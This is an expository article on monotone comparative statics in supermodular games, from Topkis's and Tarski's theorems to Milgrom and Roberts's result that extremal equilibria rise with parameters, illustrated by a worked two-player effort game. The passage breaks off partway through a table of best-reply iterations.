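# Monotone comparative statics in supermodular games: when a unique equilibrium rises with a player's parameters

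## Games, best replies and the question of what a parameter does

Comparative statics is the study of how a model's solution changes with a number set outside the model, such as a tax, a production cost or the value of a prize. Monotone comparative statics covers only the direction of the change. Its best-known results in game theory concern supermodular games, in which more action by one player makes more action worthwhile for the others. If such a game has a single equilibrium, and a change raises some player's return to acting without lowering anyone else's, then no player does less than before.

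Donald Topkis introduced these games in 1979, and they turned out to be common. Milgrom and Roberts found the same structure in models of price competition, arms races, bank runs and the adoption of new technology in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (1990). When more depositors withdraw their money from a bank, for instance, the remaining depositors often have more reason to do the same.

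### Players, actions and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player. The payoff is a number assigned to every combination of actions, so how well one player does depends on what the others do. A player's best reply is an action that gives the highest payoff given the others' actions, and there may be more than one. A Nash equilibrium, here called an equilibrium, is a list of actions, one per player, in which each action is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own action.

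Take two players who each choose an effort between 0 and 10. Write x_1 and x_2 for the efforts. The payoff of player i, whose partner is player j, is

(a_i + b·x_j)·x_i − x_i²/2

The bracket is the return on each unit of the player's own effort. One part of it, a_i, is specific to the player, and the other, b·x_j, grows with the partner's effort. The last term is the cost of effort, which rises faster the harder the player works. The numbers a_1, a_2 and b are parameters, which the players take as fixed. The analyst asks what happens when one of them changes.

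*14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games* (Yildiz, 2010) opens with a closely related game, Peter Diamond's search model. Many people look for a partner to do business with, and each person's effort lowers their own payoff by half its square. The chance of finding a match is that effort multiplied by an increasing function of everyone else's average effort, so searching is more worthwhile when others search too.

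In the two-player game, player i's payoff is m·x_i − x_i²/2, where m = a_i + b·x_j. This equals m²/2 − (x_i − m)²/2. Player i does not control the first term, and the second is a loss that is zero when x_i = m. So the best reply is a_i + b·x_j, or the nearest end of the range if that number falls outside 0 to 10.

Suppose a_1 = a_2 = 2 and b = 0.5. A player's best reply is 2 if the partner makes no effort and 7 if the partner makes the maximum effort of 10. In equilibrium, each player's effort is 2 plus half of the other's. Substituting one equation into the other gives x_1 = 3 + x_1/4, so the only solution is x_1 = x_2 = 4. Each player then earns 8, and a player who alone switched to 3 or 5 would earn 7.5.

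In a square with x_1 along the bottom and x_2 up the side, player 2's best replies form a straight line with slope 1/2, from height 2 on the left edge to height 7 on the right edge. Player 1's best replies form a straight line with slope 2, from x_1 = 2 on the bottom edge to x_1 = 7 on the top edge. The lines cross once, at (4, 4).

### When one player's effort makes another's worth more

The upward slope comes from a property of the payoffs called increasing differences, which means that the gain from raising one variable does not fall when another variable rises. Suppose player 1 considers raising effort from 2 to 3. If player 2 does nothing, player 1's payoff drops from 2 to 1.5, a loss of 0.5. If player 2's effort is 4, the same step raises player 1's payoff from 6 to 7.5, a gain of 1.5, so the step is worth 2 more than when player 2 does nothing.

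In symbols, a function f(x, t) has increasing differences if, for any x′ above x and t′ above t,

f(x′, t′) − f(x, t′) ≥ f(x′, t) − f(x, t)

The second variable can be another player's action or a parameter, and the theory needs both uses.

Under increasing differences, a higher action by one player raises the other's gain from doing more, but it can raise or lower the other's payoff. In the arms race that Milgrom and Roberts model, a bigger enemy arsenal raises the return to further arming, even though it would leave most countries worse off. In the effort game, subtracting any amount that depends only on x_j from player i's payoff leaves every best reply unchanged.

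Economists call actions strategic complements when a player's best reply rises with the other players' actions, and strategic substitutes when it falls. Milgrom and Roberts credit the first term to Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, who used it in 1985 for games with upward-sloping best replies. Prices of rival products are often complements, because a firm can gain more from raising its price when its competitors charge more. Output decisions are often substitutes, because a rival's extra output lowers the price and makes a firm's own extra output less profitable.

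An action may also have several parts. A country in an arms race chooses a stock of weapons for each year, and a firm may choose a price together with an advertising budget. The parts then have to support one another, and the condition for that is supermodularity. Take any two combinations x and y. Build a low combination, x∧y, from the lower of the two values in each position, and a high one, x∨y, from the higher. The function f is supermodular if, for all x and y,

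f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x∧y) + f(x∨y)

An example from Yildiz has two inputs, each either off (0) or on (1). Output is 0 with both off, 1 with only one on, and 3 with both on. Let x be "first on, second off" and y the reverse. The outputs at x and y sum to 1 + 1 = 2, which is less than the 0 + 3 = 3 from adding the outputs with both off and both on, so the supermodularity inequality holds. Equivalently, switching on the second input adds 1 to output when the first is off and 2 when the first is on.

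When the action is a single number, every function satisfies the condition, because the lower and higher of any two numbers are just those two numbers, which makes both sides of the inequality the same. This is true of the effort game, so the argument there relies entirely on increasing differences between the players.

For smooth functions, increasing differences can be checked with a cross-derivative. Differentiating a payoff with respect to x_i and then with respect to another variable shows how the rate at which the payoff grows with x_i changes as the other variable rises. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, states that when each variable is a single number ranging over an interval, increasing differences hold exactly when this cross-derivative is nowhere negative. The same test, applied to every pair of different variables, identifies supermodular functions. It doesn't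 restrict the second derivative in any single variable, so the payoff can curve up, down or both ways in that variable.

In the effort game the first derivative is a_i + b·x_j − x_i. Its derivative with respect to x_j is b, which is 0.5, so the efforts are complements. Its derivative is 1 with respect to a_i and 0 with respect to a_j. With efforts held fixed, raising a_1 therefore raises player 1's return to effort and doesn't change player 2's.

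A supermodular game, as Milgrom and Roberts define it, meets four conditions for every player:

- The action set is a complete lattice, an ordered set in which every collection of actions has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The interval from 0 to 10 is one; so is a finite list of numbers.
- The payoff is suitably continuous and has a finite upper bound.
- The payoff is supermodular in the player's own action.
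- The payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and the others' actions.

Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, give the smooth version, in which the last two conditions become restrictions on the signs of cross-derivatives. The effort game meets all four conditions.

### What "rises" means for a list of actions

An equilibrium is a list of actions, one for each player. By the usual rule, one list lies above another if no player's action is lower in it. So (5, 4) lies above (4, 4), and (5, 5) lies above both. Neither of (6, 3) and (4, 4) lies above the other, even though the first has the larger total. Showing that an equilibrium rises therefore means showing that no player cuts back, even in a game with a hundred players.

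"Rises" is also weaker than in ordinary speech, because it includes staying the same. Sarver writes "nondecreasing" and Yildiz "weakly increasing" for the same idea. Without further assumptions, the theory rules out a fall but does not guarantee a strict increase. If a_1 were 12, player 1 would already be at the limit of 10, and raising a_1 to 13 would change nothing. If efforts had to be whole numbers and the partner's effort were 4, raising a_1 from 2 to 2.3 would move player 1's ideal effort from 4 to 4.3, but the best whole number would still be 4. A player whom nobody else affects (b = 0) has no reason to change effort when someone else's parameter changes.

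### The calculus method

Economists were answering questions of this sort long before the literature on supermodular games. Partovi and Caputo (2013), in *A Complete Method of Comparative Statics for Optimization Problems (Unabbreviated Version)*, begin their account with Cournot, who proved in 1838 that a monopolist facing a higher tax per unit would cut output and raise its price. Paul Samuelson turned such exercises into a standard procedure in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), which grew out of his 1940 Harvard thesis. Backhouse (2015), in *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis*, judges that the book came to define how most economists did theory.

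The routine begins from the fact that at the top of a smooth hill the slope is zero. For a single decision-maker who picks x to maximize f(x, t), write f_x for the derivative with respect to x, and f_xx and f_xt for the derivatives of f_x with respect to x and t. The steps are:

1. Write down the first-order condition, f_x = 0, and assume that f_xx is negative at the solution, so that the point is a peak. A result called the implicit function theorem then ensures that the best choice x* varies smoothly with t.
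2. Differentiate the condition with respect to t, which gives f_xx·(dx*/dt) + f_xt = 0.
3. Solve for the rate of change: dx*/dt = −f_xt/f_xx.

Since f_xx is negative, the best choice rises with t when f_xt, the same cross-derivative as before, is positive and falls when it is negative. In the effort game, with the partner's effort held fixed, f_xt for the parameter a_i is 1 and f_xx is −1, so the best reply rises one for one with a_i.

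The two players' first-order conditions are a_1 + b·x_2 − x_1 = 0 and a_2 + b·x_1 − x_2 = 0. Differentiating both with respect to a_1 and solving gives dx_1/da_1 = 1/(1 − b²) and dx_2/da_1 = b/(1 − b²). Both rates are positive at b = 0.5. If b were above 1 and the best-reply lines still crossed inside the square, both rates would be negative, even though every payoff would still have increasing differences.

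Samuelson had an argument for setting that second case aside. Backhouse explains that he saw that a group of people does not maximize anything, so the conditions for a maximum cannot determine the signs for the group as a whole. He instead assumed that the equilibrium is stable, reasoning that unstable positions do not last and observers will seldom see them. When b is above 1, each player responds to a small change in the other's effort with a larger one, so the two move away from the crossing point.

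### Why economists wanted a method that needs only order

Sarver lists four conditions that the calculus method requires for a single choice: a solution exists, the payoff is twice continuously differentiable, the payoff is strictly concave (it curves downwards everywhere), and the solution lies in the interior of the allowed range. Each of these can fail in ordinary problems. If a player is stuck at the limit of 10, the slope of the payoff is still positive there, so the first-order condition does not hold. If a firm pays a fixed cost only when it opens, its profit function has a jump.

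Concavity is the most awkward of the four, because it can require assumptions that have no bearing on the answer. In Sarver's example, a monopolist chooses output x, and a parameter t lowers its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, so output should rise with t. Proving this by calculus requires profit to be concave, and the natural way to ensure that is to assume, among other things, that the price customers will pay falls faster and faster as output grows. Sarver thinks this assumption is unrealistic. It also looks irrelevant, since the cross-derivative of profit in x and t contains only the cost function. Topkis's theorem on a single player's best choice, from work of 1968 to 1979, gives the same conclusion without restricting demand. It also covers a firm with a fixed cost, provided that the fixed cost does not rise with t.

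A derivative describes what happens near one point, but derivatives can also be used to study large changes in a parameter, such as those caused by a new law or a merger. Samuelson insisted in his thesis that economics is about finite movements, and that mathematicians had developed calculus "with just such finite applications in view" (quoted by Backhouse). One can add up the small changes between the old parameter value and the new, so long as the assumptions hold at every value along the way. They can fail because the solution hits a limit or jumps. Some comparisons also have no natural path between their two ends. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on: "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, give the example of comparing a monopolist with a social planner, two decision-makers with related aims, and call such two-way comparisons ubiquitous in economics.

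In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) wanted to explain why firms were leaving mass production for flexible equipment, broader product lines and quicker delivery. They used a method that "requires neither differentiability nor convexity". In *Comparing Equilibria*, Milgrom and Roberts (1994) argued for such methods more generally. Their approach uses only a subset of the traditional assumptions, and it handles discrete changes even when a model has several equilibria. They also valued it for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on. Vives and Vravosinos add that, in games, it can handle indivisible choices and actions that are whole plans, such as a rule for what to do in each future situation.

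The ordinal method is general, but it gives only the direction of a change, not its size. With calculus, an analyst can compute how much effort changes per unit of a_1, which is often what a policymaker wants to know. Partovi and Caputo, who use differential methods, describe the ordinal method as in some ways a complement to theirs, which seems fair. Strulovici and Weber (2010) note that before ordinal methods, the implicit function theorem was the standard tool for finding the direction of a change, apart from computing the solutions outright.

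In the effort game, if a_1 rises from 2 to 3 while a_2 and b stay the same, player 1's best reply to an effort of 4 rises from 4 to 5. This is the direct effect, the change in a best reply with the others' actions held fixed. Player 2's payoff formula has not changed, so player 2 has a reason to act differently only because player 1 may. The indirect effect is the further change as the players respond to one another. When the best replies are two straight lines, the new equilibrium is easy to find where they cross. With many players, actions with several components and payoffs that are not known exactly, the analyst may know little more than that the game is supermodular. According to Milgrom and Roberts, Topkis proved in 1979 that such games have a largest and a smallest equilibrium. Theorems on how those equilibria move with a parameter followed between 1987 and 1990. The question here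 is which actions rise when one player's parameter rises.

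## Topkis, 1968 to 1979: when one player's best choice rises with a parameter

When the other players' actions are held fixed, a game reduces to one player choosing x to maximize f(x, t). Donald Topkis worked out when the best x rises with the parameter t, in research that began with his 1968 doctoral thesis. He published the general theory in 1978 in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*. A function is submodular when its negative is supermodular, so minimizing one is the same problem as maximizing the other. In 1979 he applied the theory to games, where the other players' actions take the place of t.

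### Comparing sets of best choices

A player can have more than one best choice. In the effort game, where the payoff is m·x − x²/2, if m is 4.5 and efforts must be whole numbers, then 4 and 5 are both best, each earning 10. The theory therefore needs a rule for when one set of choices lies above another.

The rule, called the strong set order, is that set A is above set B if, for any a in A and b in B, the higher of the two is in A and the lower is in B. For single numbers, this restricts the sets only when a is below b, and then both numbers must be in both sets. So {5, 6} is above {4, 5}, which is above {4}.

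The strong set order is demanding. In an example from *Supermodular Games* (Yildiz, 2024), the set {1, 2, 3, 4} is above {0, 1, 2, 3} but not above {−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5}, even though the last set has a lower minimum, maximum and average. The second comparison fails because 1 in the first set is less than 1.5 in the last, so the order would require the first set to contain 1.5 as well. When A is above B, the largest element of A is at least as high as the largest element of B, and likewise for the smallest elements. If each set has one element, the strong set order is the ordinary comparison of the two elements.

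### The theorem when the choice is one number

M(t) is the set of best choices at parameter value t. When x is a number from a fixed set and f has increasing differences in x and t, Topkis's monotonicity theorem states that M(t′) is above M(t) in the strong set order if t′ > t. *Supermodularity and Complementarity in Economics* (Amir, 2005) surveys the theory for economists in this one-dimensional form, which needs no lattice theory.

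The proof is an exchange argument that swaps the two choices. Take any x in M(t) and any x′ in M(t′). If x′ ≥ x, the pair is already in the right order. Suppose instead that x′ < x, so the player picks the larger action at the lower parameter value.

1. Since x is a best choice at t, f(x, t) − f(x′, t) ≥ 0.
2. By increasing differences, the step up from x′ to x is worth at least as much at t′ as at t: f(x, t′) − f(x′, t′) ≥ f(x, t) − f(x′, t).
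3. Since x′ is a best choice at t′, f(x, t′) − f(x′, t′) ≤ 0.

The gain from the step is at least zero at t, no smaller at t′, and at most zero at t′, so it is exactly zero at both. Therefore x and x′ tie at both values, so x is in M(t′) and x′ is in M(t), as the strong set order requires.

If the gain from a higher action strictly increases with t, the inequality in step 2 is strict, so x′ < x cannot occur. Every best choice at t′ is therefore at least as high as every best choice at t. Quint (2021) calls this the monotone selection theorem in *Lecture 5*.

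The proof only compares the payoffs of two choices, so it doesn't matter whether f is smooth or how it curves. Suppose a player can make 0, 1, 2 or 3 units of something and earns t for each. The first unit costs 2, the second costs 1 and the third costs nothing. The payoffs are:

| Units made | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
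| 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |

As t increases, the set of best choices goes from {0} to {0, 3} to {3}, rising at each step. The player never makes 1 or 2 units. The calculus method does not apply here because the choice has no derivative with respect to t and the payoff is not concave. Topkis's theorem requires only that an extra unit be worth more when t is higher.

The theorem also covers parameters that discourage action, if the analyst reverses their sign. Quint considers a monopolist that buys an input at price w and turns it into a product, whose price falls as the firm sells more. Only the input cost in the firm's profit depends on w, and a lower w makes each additional unit of input more profitable. So when w rises, the firm buys the same amount of the input or less. Quint needs no assumption about the shape of demand or of the production function.

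### Choices with several parts

When an action has several parts, the best choices at two parameter values may be impossible to rank. Suppose the player chooses (5, 1) at t and (3, 4) at t′. Neither lies above the other. Increasing differences in x and t are then not enough to show that the best choice rises with t, so the argument also uses supermodularity.

Milgrom and Roberts state the general theorem for x in any lattice and t in any partially ordered set, which means that t can itself be a list. Suppose f is supermodular in x at each t and has increasing differences in x and t. If t′ ≥ t, x is in M(t) and x′ is in M(t′), then x∧x′ is in M(t) and x∨x′ is in M(t′). The proof now has four steps:

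1. Since x is a best choice at t, f(x, t) − f(x∧x′, t) ≥ 0.
2. By supermodularity at t, f(x∨x′, t) − f(x′, t) ≥ f(x, t) − f(x∧x′, t).
3. By increasing differences, f(x∨x′, t′) − f(x′, t′) ≥ f(x∨x′, t) − f(x′, t).
4. Since x′ is a best choice at t′, f(x∨x′, t′) − f(x′, t′) ≤ 0.

As before, every difference in the chain must be zero, so x∧x′ is as good as x at t, and x∨x′ is as good as x′ at t′. If the best choice is unique at each parameter value, no component of it falls when the parameter rises from t to t′. In the example, if (5, 1) is best at t and (3, 4) is best at t′, then (3, 1) must also be best at t and (5, 4) must also be best at t′.

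Setting t′ = t shows that if x and x′ are both best choices at t, so are x∧x′ and x∨x′. The set of best choices is therefore a sublattice, meaning that it contains the meet and join of any two of its elements. With suitable continuity, a player choosing from a complete lattice has a largest and a smallest best choice.

### The derivative test

Topkis also gave the cross-derivative test for supermodularity. It applies when f is twice continuously differentiable on an open set around a box of possible choices, and it requires ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j ≥ 0 at every point of the box for every pair of different parts i and j.

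With two parts, the proof is a matter of adding up. Let x_1 rise from p to q and x_2 rise from r to s. The amount by which the higher x_2 increases the gain from raising x_1 is

[f(q, s) − f(p, s)] − [f(q, r) − f(p, r)]

and this equals the integral of the cross-derivative over the rectangle with those corners. If the cross-derivative is never negative, neither is the integral. If it is negative at some point, it is also negative on a small rectangle nearby, and the supermodularity inequality fails there.

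Yildiz's *Supermodularity* gives a proof for more than two parts that changes one part at a time. Going from x∧y to x raises the parts in which x is higher than y. Going from y to x∨y raises the same parts by the same amounts, but from a starting point that is at least as high in all the others. Each step from y to x∨y is therefore worth at least as much as the same step from x∧y to x. Adding up the steps gives the supermodularity inequality. So with three activities and one parameter, there are six cross-derivatives to check, three between pairs of activities and three between an activity and the parameter.

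Second derivatives with respect to a single variable do not affect supermodularity, because a term h(x_1) that depends on x_1 alone adds equal amounts to both sides of the inequality. So h can include a fixed cost, a kink or a cost that rises ever more slowly. If h is not smooth, the derivative test still works on the rest of the function.

Replacing a payoff by an increasing function of itself, such as its logarithm, doesn't change the best choices but can change whether the payoff is supermodular. Yildiz uses this to study a seller who sets a price p, has a cost of c per unit and sells D(p) units. The logarithm of profit is log(p − c) + log D(p). Its cross-derivative in p and c is 1/(p − c)², which is positive, so the seller's best price rises with c for any demand function.

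### When a player's own activities are substitutes

Supermodularity in a player's own action is easy to overlook, because it holds automatically when the action is a single number. With two activities it can fail, and then a higher return to one of them can reduce the other. Suppose a player chooses x and y, each between 0 and 10, and has the payoff

t·x + 6y − x²/2 − y²/2 − 0.5·x·y

The parameter t raises the return to x and doesn't directly affect the return to y, so the payoff has increasing differences in (x, y) and t. But the cross-derivative in x and y is −0.5, so doing more of one activity lowers the return to the other, perhaps because both tire the same person.

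The first-order conditions are x = t − 0.5y and y = 6 − 0.5x. When t is 6, the best choice is (4, 4), with a payoff of 24. When t is 7.5, the best choice is (6, 3), with a payoff of 31.5. Keeping y at 4 while raising x to 6 would yield only 31. The player does more of x and less of y, even though the increase in t makes neither activity less rewarding.

The proof fails at the supermodularity step. Increasing y from 3 to 4 raises the payoff by 0.5 when x is 4 but lowers it by 0.5 when x is 6. If the last term of the payoff were +0.5·x·y, and the 6 were replaced by 3 to keep the answers within range, raising t from 3 to 4.5 would move the best choice from (6, 6) to (8, 7).

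In a game, the fall in y can lead other players to do less if their returns to acting rise with y. A theorem that no player's action falls must therefore assume that each player's own activities support one another, as well as increasing differences between players.

Firms face the same issue with capital and labour when more of either makes the other more productive. If the wage rises, Quint explains, the firm cuts labour, which makes capital less productive, so it cuts capital too. That makes labour less productive still, and every further adjustment is also a cut. If more labour instead makes capital less productive, the firm responds to a higher wage by replacing workers with machines. Yildiz calls the inputs in this case "price theory substitutes".

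### When the available choices also change

A parameter can change a player's available choices as well as the payoffs from them, and Topkis's 1978 theory covers both. Let D(t) be the set of available choices at t. If f meets the conditions of the general theorem, t′ ≥ t, and D(t′) is above D(t) in the strong set order, then M(t′) is again above M(t).

The proof needs only one addition, a check that the player could have chosen x∧x′ at t and x∨x′ at t′. The four-step argument relies on this because it compares x with x∧x′ at t, and x′ with x∨x′ at t′. Since x is in D(t) and x′ is in D(t′), the strong set order guarantees that both choices are available.

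When the choice is a single number, an interval rises in this order if neither end falls. The theory therefore treats a higher capacity limit, such as a change from [0, 3] to [0, 5], as a rise. Going from [2, 5] to [0, 5] also adds options, but it is not a rise because the lower end falls, and a player who prefers to do as little as possible would move from 2 to 0.

When a choice has several parts, a fixed set of options meets the condition only if it is a sublattice. This rules out a shared budget such as x + y ≤ 10, which allows (10, 0) and (0, 10) but not (10, 10), the combination that takes the larger value of each part. Someone with ten hours to divide between two tasks may respond to a higher return on one by spending less time on the other, even if the tasks support each other. A rule such as x − y ≤ 1, under which doing more of y makes room for more of x, does give a sublattice. In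 a 1976 paper on how to recognize sublattices, Topkis listed production, shortest-path problems and mathematical economics among the areas where he had applied the theory.

Yildiz shows that, for lists of numbers, every sublattice can be described by constraints that each involve at most two of the numbers. So a limit on the sum of three activities never defines a sublattice. He concludes that this substantially narrows the range of problems the theory can handle. It excludes the textbook problem of a consumer dividing an income among many goods.

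### From one player to a game

In 1979, Topkis treated the other players' actions as the parameter. The payoffs in a supermodular game then meet the conditions of the monotonicity theorem, so each player's set of best replies rises in the strong set order when the others choose higher actions.

According to Milgrom and Roberts, Topkis proved this for games with continuous payoffs in which each player chooses a list of numbers within fixed limits. He showed that every player has a largest and a smallest best reply to whatever the others do, and that neither reply falls when the others' actions rise.

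Given a list x of the players' actions, let B(x) be the list in which each player makes their largest best reply to the others' actions in x, and let b(x) be the corresponding list of smallest best replies. Both maps are increasing, meaning that if x is above y, then B(x) is above B(y) and b(x) is above b(y). If B(x) = x, every player is already making a best reply, so x is an equilibrium. An equilibrium therefore exists if B has a fixed point, a list that B leaves unchanged.

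Many proofs that a fixed point exists rely on continuity, but best replies can jump, as in the example where output went from 0 to 3. An increasing map from the interval [0, 10] to itself has a fixed point even if it jumps. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal at 0 and ends on or below it at 10. Because an increasing map can only jump upwards, its graph cannot pass from above the diagonal to below it without touching the diagonal.

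### Tarski's fixed-point theorem

The general result, due to the logician Alfred Tarski, is that every increasing map F from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, and that the fixed points form a complete lattice. In particular, F has a largest and a smallest fixed point. Tarski and Bronisław Knaster proved a version for families of sets in 1927. Tarski found the general form in 1939, lectured on it over the next three years and published it in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (Tarski, 1955), which also applies it to set theory, algebra and topology.

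The main step of the proof uses the set U of points x with F(x) ≥ x. The lowest point of the lattice belongs to U, since the map F cannot take it any lower. Let u be the least upper bound of U, which exists because the lattice is complete.

1. Take any x in U. Since x ≤ u and F is increasing, F(x) ≤ F(u). Since x ≤ F(x), it follows that x ≤ F(u).
2. So F(u) is an upper bound of U. Since u is the least upper bound, u ≤ F(u).
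3. Apply F to both sides: F(u) ≤ F(F(u)). So the map does not lower F(u) either, and F(u) belongs to U.
4. Since u is an upper bound of U, F(u) ≤ u.

Steps 2 and 4 give F(u) = u. Every fixed point belongs to U and is therefore at most u, so u is the largest fixed point. The same argument with the order reversed shows that the greatest lower bound of the points x with F(x) ≤ x is the smallest fixed point.

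The lattice has to be complete. Anne Davis proved that if every increasing map on a lattice has a fixed point, the lattice is complete. For example, consider a variant of the effort game in which each player's best reply is 2 plus twice the partner's effort, and effort has no upper limit. Each player always wants to do more than the other, so there is no equilibrium. If effort is limited to 10, both players making the maximum effort is an equilibrium.

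### The largest and smallest equilibria

Tarski's theorem gives the map B a largest fixed point u, which is an equilibrium. It is also the largest equilibrium, even counting those in which some player makes a best reply other than the largest. To see this, take any equilibrium x. Each player's action in x is a best reply, so it is at most that player's largest best reply. Hence x ≤ B(x), so x is in U and x ≤ u. By the same reasoning, the smallest fixed point of b is the smallest equilibrium.

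In the original effort game, each player's best reply is 2 plus half the partner's effort. The best-reply map lowers neither coordinate of a point when x_1 ≤ 2 + x_2/2 and x_2 ≤ 2 + x_1/2. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives x_1 ≤ 3 + x_1/4, so x_1 is at most 4, and by symmetry so is x_2. The least upper bound of these points is (4, 4), the equilibrium found earlier by solving the equations. The smallest equilibrium is also (4, 4), so it is the only one.

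If efforts must be whole numbers, the same game has three equilibria, (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). When the partner's effort is 5, efforts of 4 and 5 are equally good, so neither player gains by leaving (5, 5). When the partner's effort is 3, efforts of 3 and 4 are equally good, so (3, 3) is also an equilibrium. But (3, 3) is not a fixed point of B, because the largest best reply to 3 is 4, so the argument needs both maps.

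Topkis also gave a procedure for computing the two equilibria. Yildiz describes a method that starts with everyone at their highest action and applies B repeatedly. In the whole-number game, this goes from (10, 10) to (7, 7), (6, 6) and then (5, 5), where it stops. Applying b from the lowest actions goes from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and then (3, 3). With a continuous range of actions, the steps may never end, but they converge to the largest and smallest equilibria under the continuity conditions of a supermodular game.

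Later work described the equilibria in between. Vives and Vravosinos credit Vives and Zhou with showing that the set of equilibria is a complete lattice. Tarski's theorem does not give this directly, because it applies to maps with one value at each point, and players may have several best replies. Zhou extended the theorem to cover such cases in 1994. Yu (2024), in *Existence and Structure of Nash Equilibria for Supermodular Games*, found that Zhou's proof for games relied on a false statement about compact sets in a lattice. Yu repaired the proof and extended the result to games in which one player's action can limit which actions the others can choose.

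## 1985 to 1990: from rising best replies to a rising equilibrium

Topkis's 1979 results describe the equilibria of a single game. Several groups of researchers then worked out how those equilibria move when a parameter changes.

### Who supplied what

The terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" came from industrial economics. In the 1983 working paper *Multimarket Oligopoly*, which became their 1985 article, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer studied firms that meet in more than one market. A firm's actions in one market can change its costs in another, where its rivals will react. Whether the reaction helps the firm depends partly on whether the firms' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. They found, for example, that firms underinvest in fixed costs when actions are complements, whereas earlier studies had emphasized excess capacity.

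Xavier Vives brought Topkis's games into this field in a 1985 working paper on oligopoly. According to Vives and Vravosinos, he defined a game of strategic complementarities directly by its best replies, requiring that every player have a largest and a smallest best reply and that neither fall when the others' actions rise. Vives (1990), *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, then used lattice methods to show that equilibria exist and to describe how they are ordered. He did not need payoffs to be quasiconcave. When an action is a single number, this standard condition rules out a payoff that falls and then rises again as the action increases.

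Neither of these advances concerned a parameter. Lippman, Mamer and McCardle (1987), in *Comparative statics in non-cooperative games via transfinitely iterated play*, assumed that best replies rise with a parameter as well as with the other players' actions. For games in which each player always has exactly one best reply, they showed that one can pick an equilibrium at each parameter value so that the chosen equilibrium never falls as the parameter rises. Matthew Sobel extended the result in 1988 to players with several best replies.

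Milgrom and Roberts showed that the largest and smallest equilibria rise. This is more useful than knowing only that some selection of equilibria rises, because an analyst can compute the two extremes and knows that every other equilibrium lies between them. When each game has only one equilibrium, the two results are equivalent, so for games with single best replies, the result on a unique equilibrium already followed from the 1987 paper.

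### The theorem and its proof from Tarski

Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 6 concerns a family of supermodular games indexed by a parameter t. If every player's payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and t, whatever the others do, then the largest and smallest equilibria never fall when t rises. In smooth games, one can check this condition with the cross-derivative test.

The proof combines Topkis's theorem on a single player's choice with Tarski's description of the largest fixed point. B(x, t) denotes the list of the players' largest best replies to x when the parameter is t, and t′ is a parameter value above t.

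1. By Topkis's theorem, no player's largest best reply falls when the parameter rises and the others' actions stay the same. So B(x, t′) ≥ B(x, t) for every list x.
2. Let U(t) be the set of lists x with B(x, t) ≥ x. If x is in U(t), then B(x, t′) ≥ B(x, t) ≥ x, so x is also in U(t′). Raising the parameter can add lists to this set but cannot remove any.
3. By Tarski's theorem, the largest equilibrium is the least upper bound of the set. Adding lists to a set cannot lower its least upper bound, so the largest equilibrium at t′ is at least as high as the one at t.

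The smallest equilibrium is the greatest lower bound of the strategy lists that the smallest best replies do not raise. A higher parameter can only remove lists from that set, so the smallest equilibrium cannot fall.

If the game has a unique equilibrium at both t and t′, that equilibrium is also the largest, so no player's action falls when the parameter rises from t to t′. If the equilibrium is unique only at t, it is also the smallest equilibrium at t. The smallest equilibrium at t′ is at least as high, so no player's action falls, whichever equilibrium they play at t′. If the equilibrium is unique only at t′, it is at least as high as every equilibrium at t, because the largest equilibrium does not fall either.

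After step 1, the proof requires only that the largest and smallest best replies exist and rise with the others' actions and with t. It makes no further use of payoffs, so the theorem also holds for games that fit Vives's definition.

### Why one player's parameter is enough

The theorem imposes its condition on every player, but a player whose payoff doesn't depend on t meets it automatically. The gain from a higher action is the same at every t, and increasing differences require only that this gain not fall as t rises. A parameter that only adds or subtracts a fixed sum, such as a licence fee that a player owes whatever they do, also meets the condition for this reason.

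In the effort game, raising a_1 from 2 to 3 therefore satisfies the condition for both players, although it changes only player 1's best replies. Before the change, the highest point of the set U was (4, 4). The change relaxes x_1 ≤ 2 + x_2/2 to x_1 ≤ 3 + x_2/2. The other restriction is still x_2 ≤ 2 + x_1/2, but a higher x_1 now allows a higher x_2. Substituting one restriction into the other gives x_1 ≤ 4 + x_1/4, so x_1 is at most 16/3 and x_2 at most 14/3. The new equilibrium is approximately (5.33, 4.67).

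Milgrom and Roberts apply the theorem in the same way to price competition between substitute products. Under their conditions on demand, if only one firm's cost rises, every firm's price rises.

*Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2026) still uses this argument. It considers agents who each choose a set of tasks, bear the cost of those tasks and receive a share of the joint output. Suppose an agent's share rises from t to t′. The gain from taking on extra tasks increases by t′ − t times the output they add, which is never negative because extra tasks never reduce output. So the agent's largest best reply rises with the share. To show that the largest equilibrium also rises, the paper starts with every agent doing every task and has the agents repeatedly make their largest best replies, once under the original shares and once under the raised ones.

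### Replying upward from the old equilibrium

The proof from Tarski's theorem compares the old and new equilibria without showing how players would get from one to the other. Another proof starts at the old equilibrium x*, raises the parameter and lets the players respond in turn.

At x*, each player's action is a best reply under the old parameter, so it is no higher than that player's largest best reply. Raising the parameter does not lower any player's largest best reply, so each one is still at least as high as the player's current action. If one player moves up to their largest best reply, the others' largest best replies cannot fall, so the others still have no reason to move down. The same is true after every later move.

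The actions never fall and cannot exceed their upper limits, so they converge. With continuous payoffs, the limit is an equilibrium. Each time a player moves, no alternative action does better than the chosen one, and by continuity this remains true in the limit. Since the actions never fall, the new equilibrium is at least as high as x*. If the new game has only one equilibrium, the process must converge to it.

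When a_1 rises from 2 to 3, player 1's best reply becomes 3 + x_2/2 and player 2's remains 2 + x_1/2. The moves are:

| Move | Player replying | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.25 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.25 | 4.625 |
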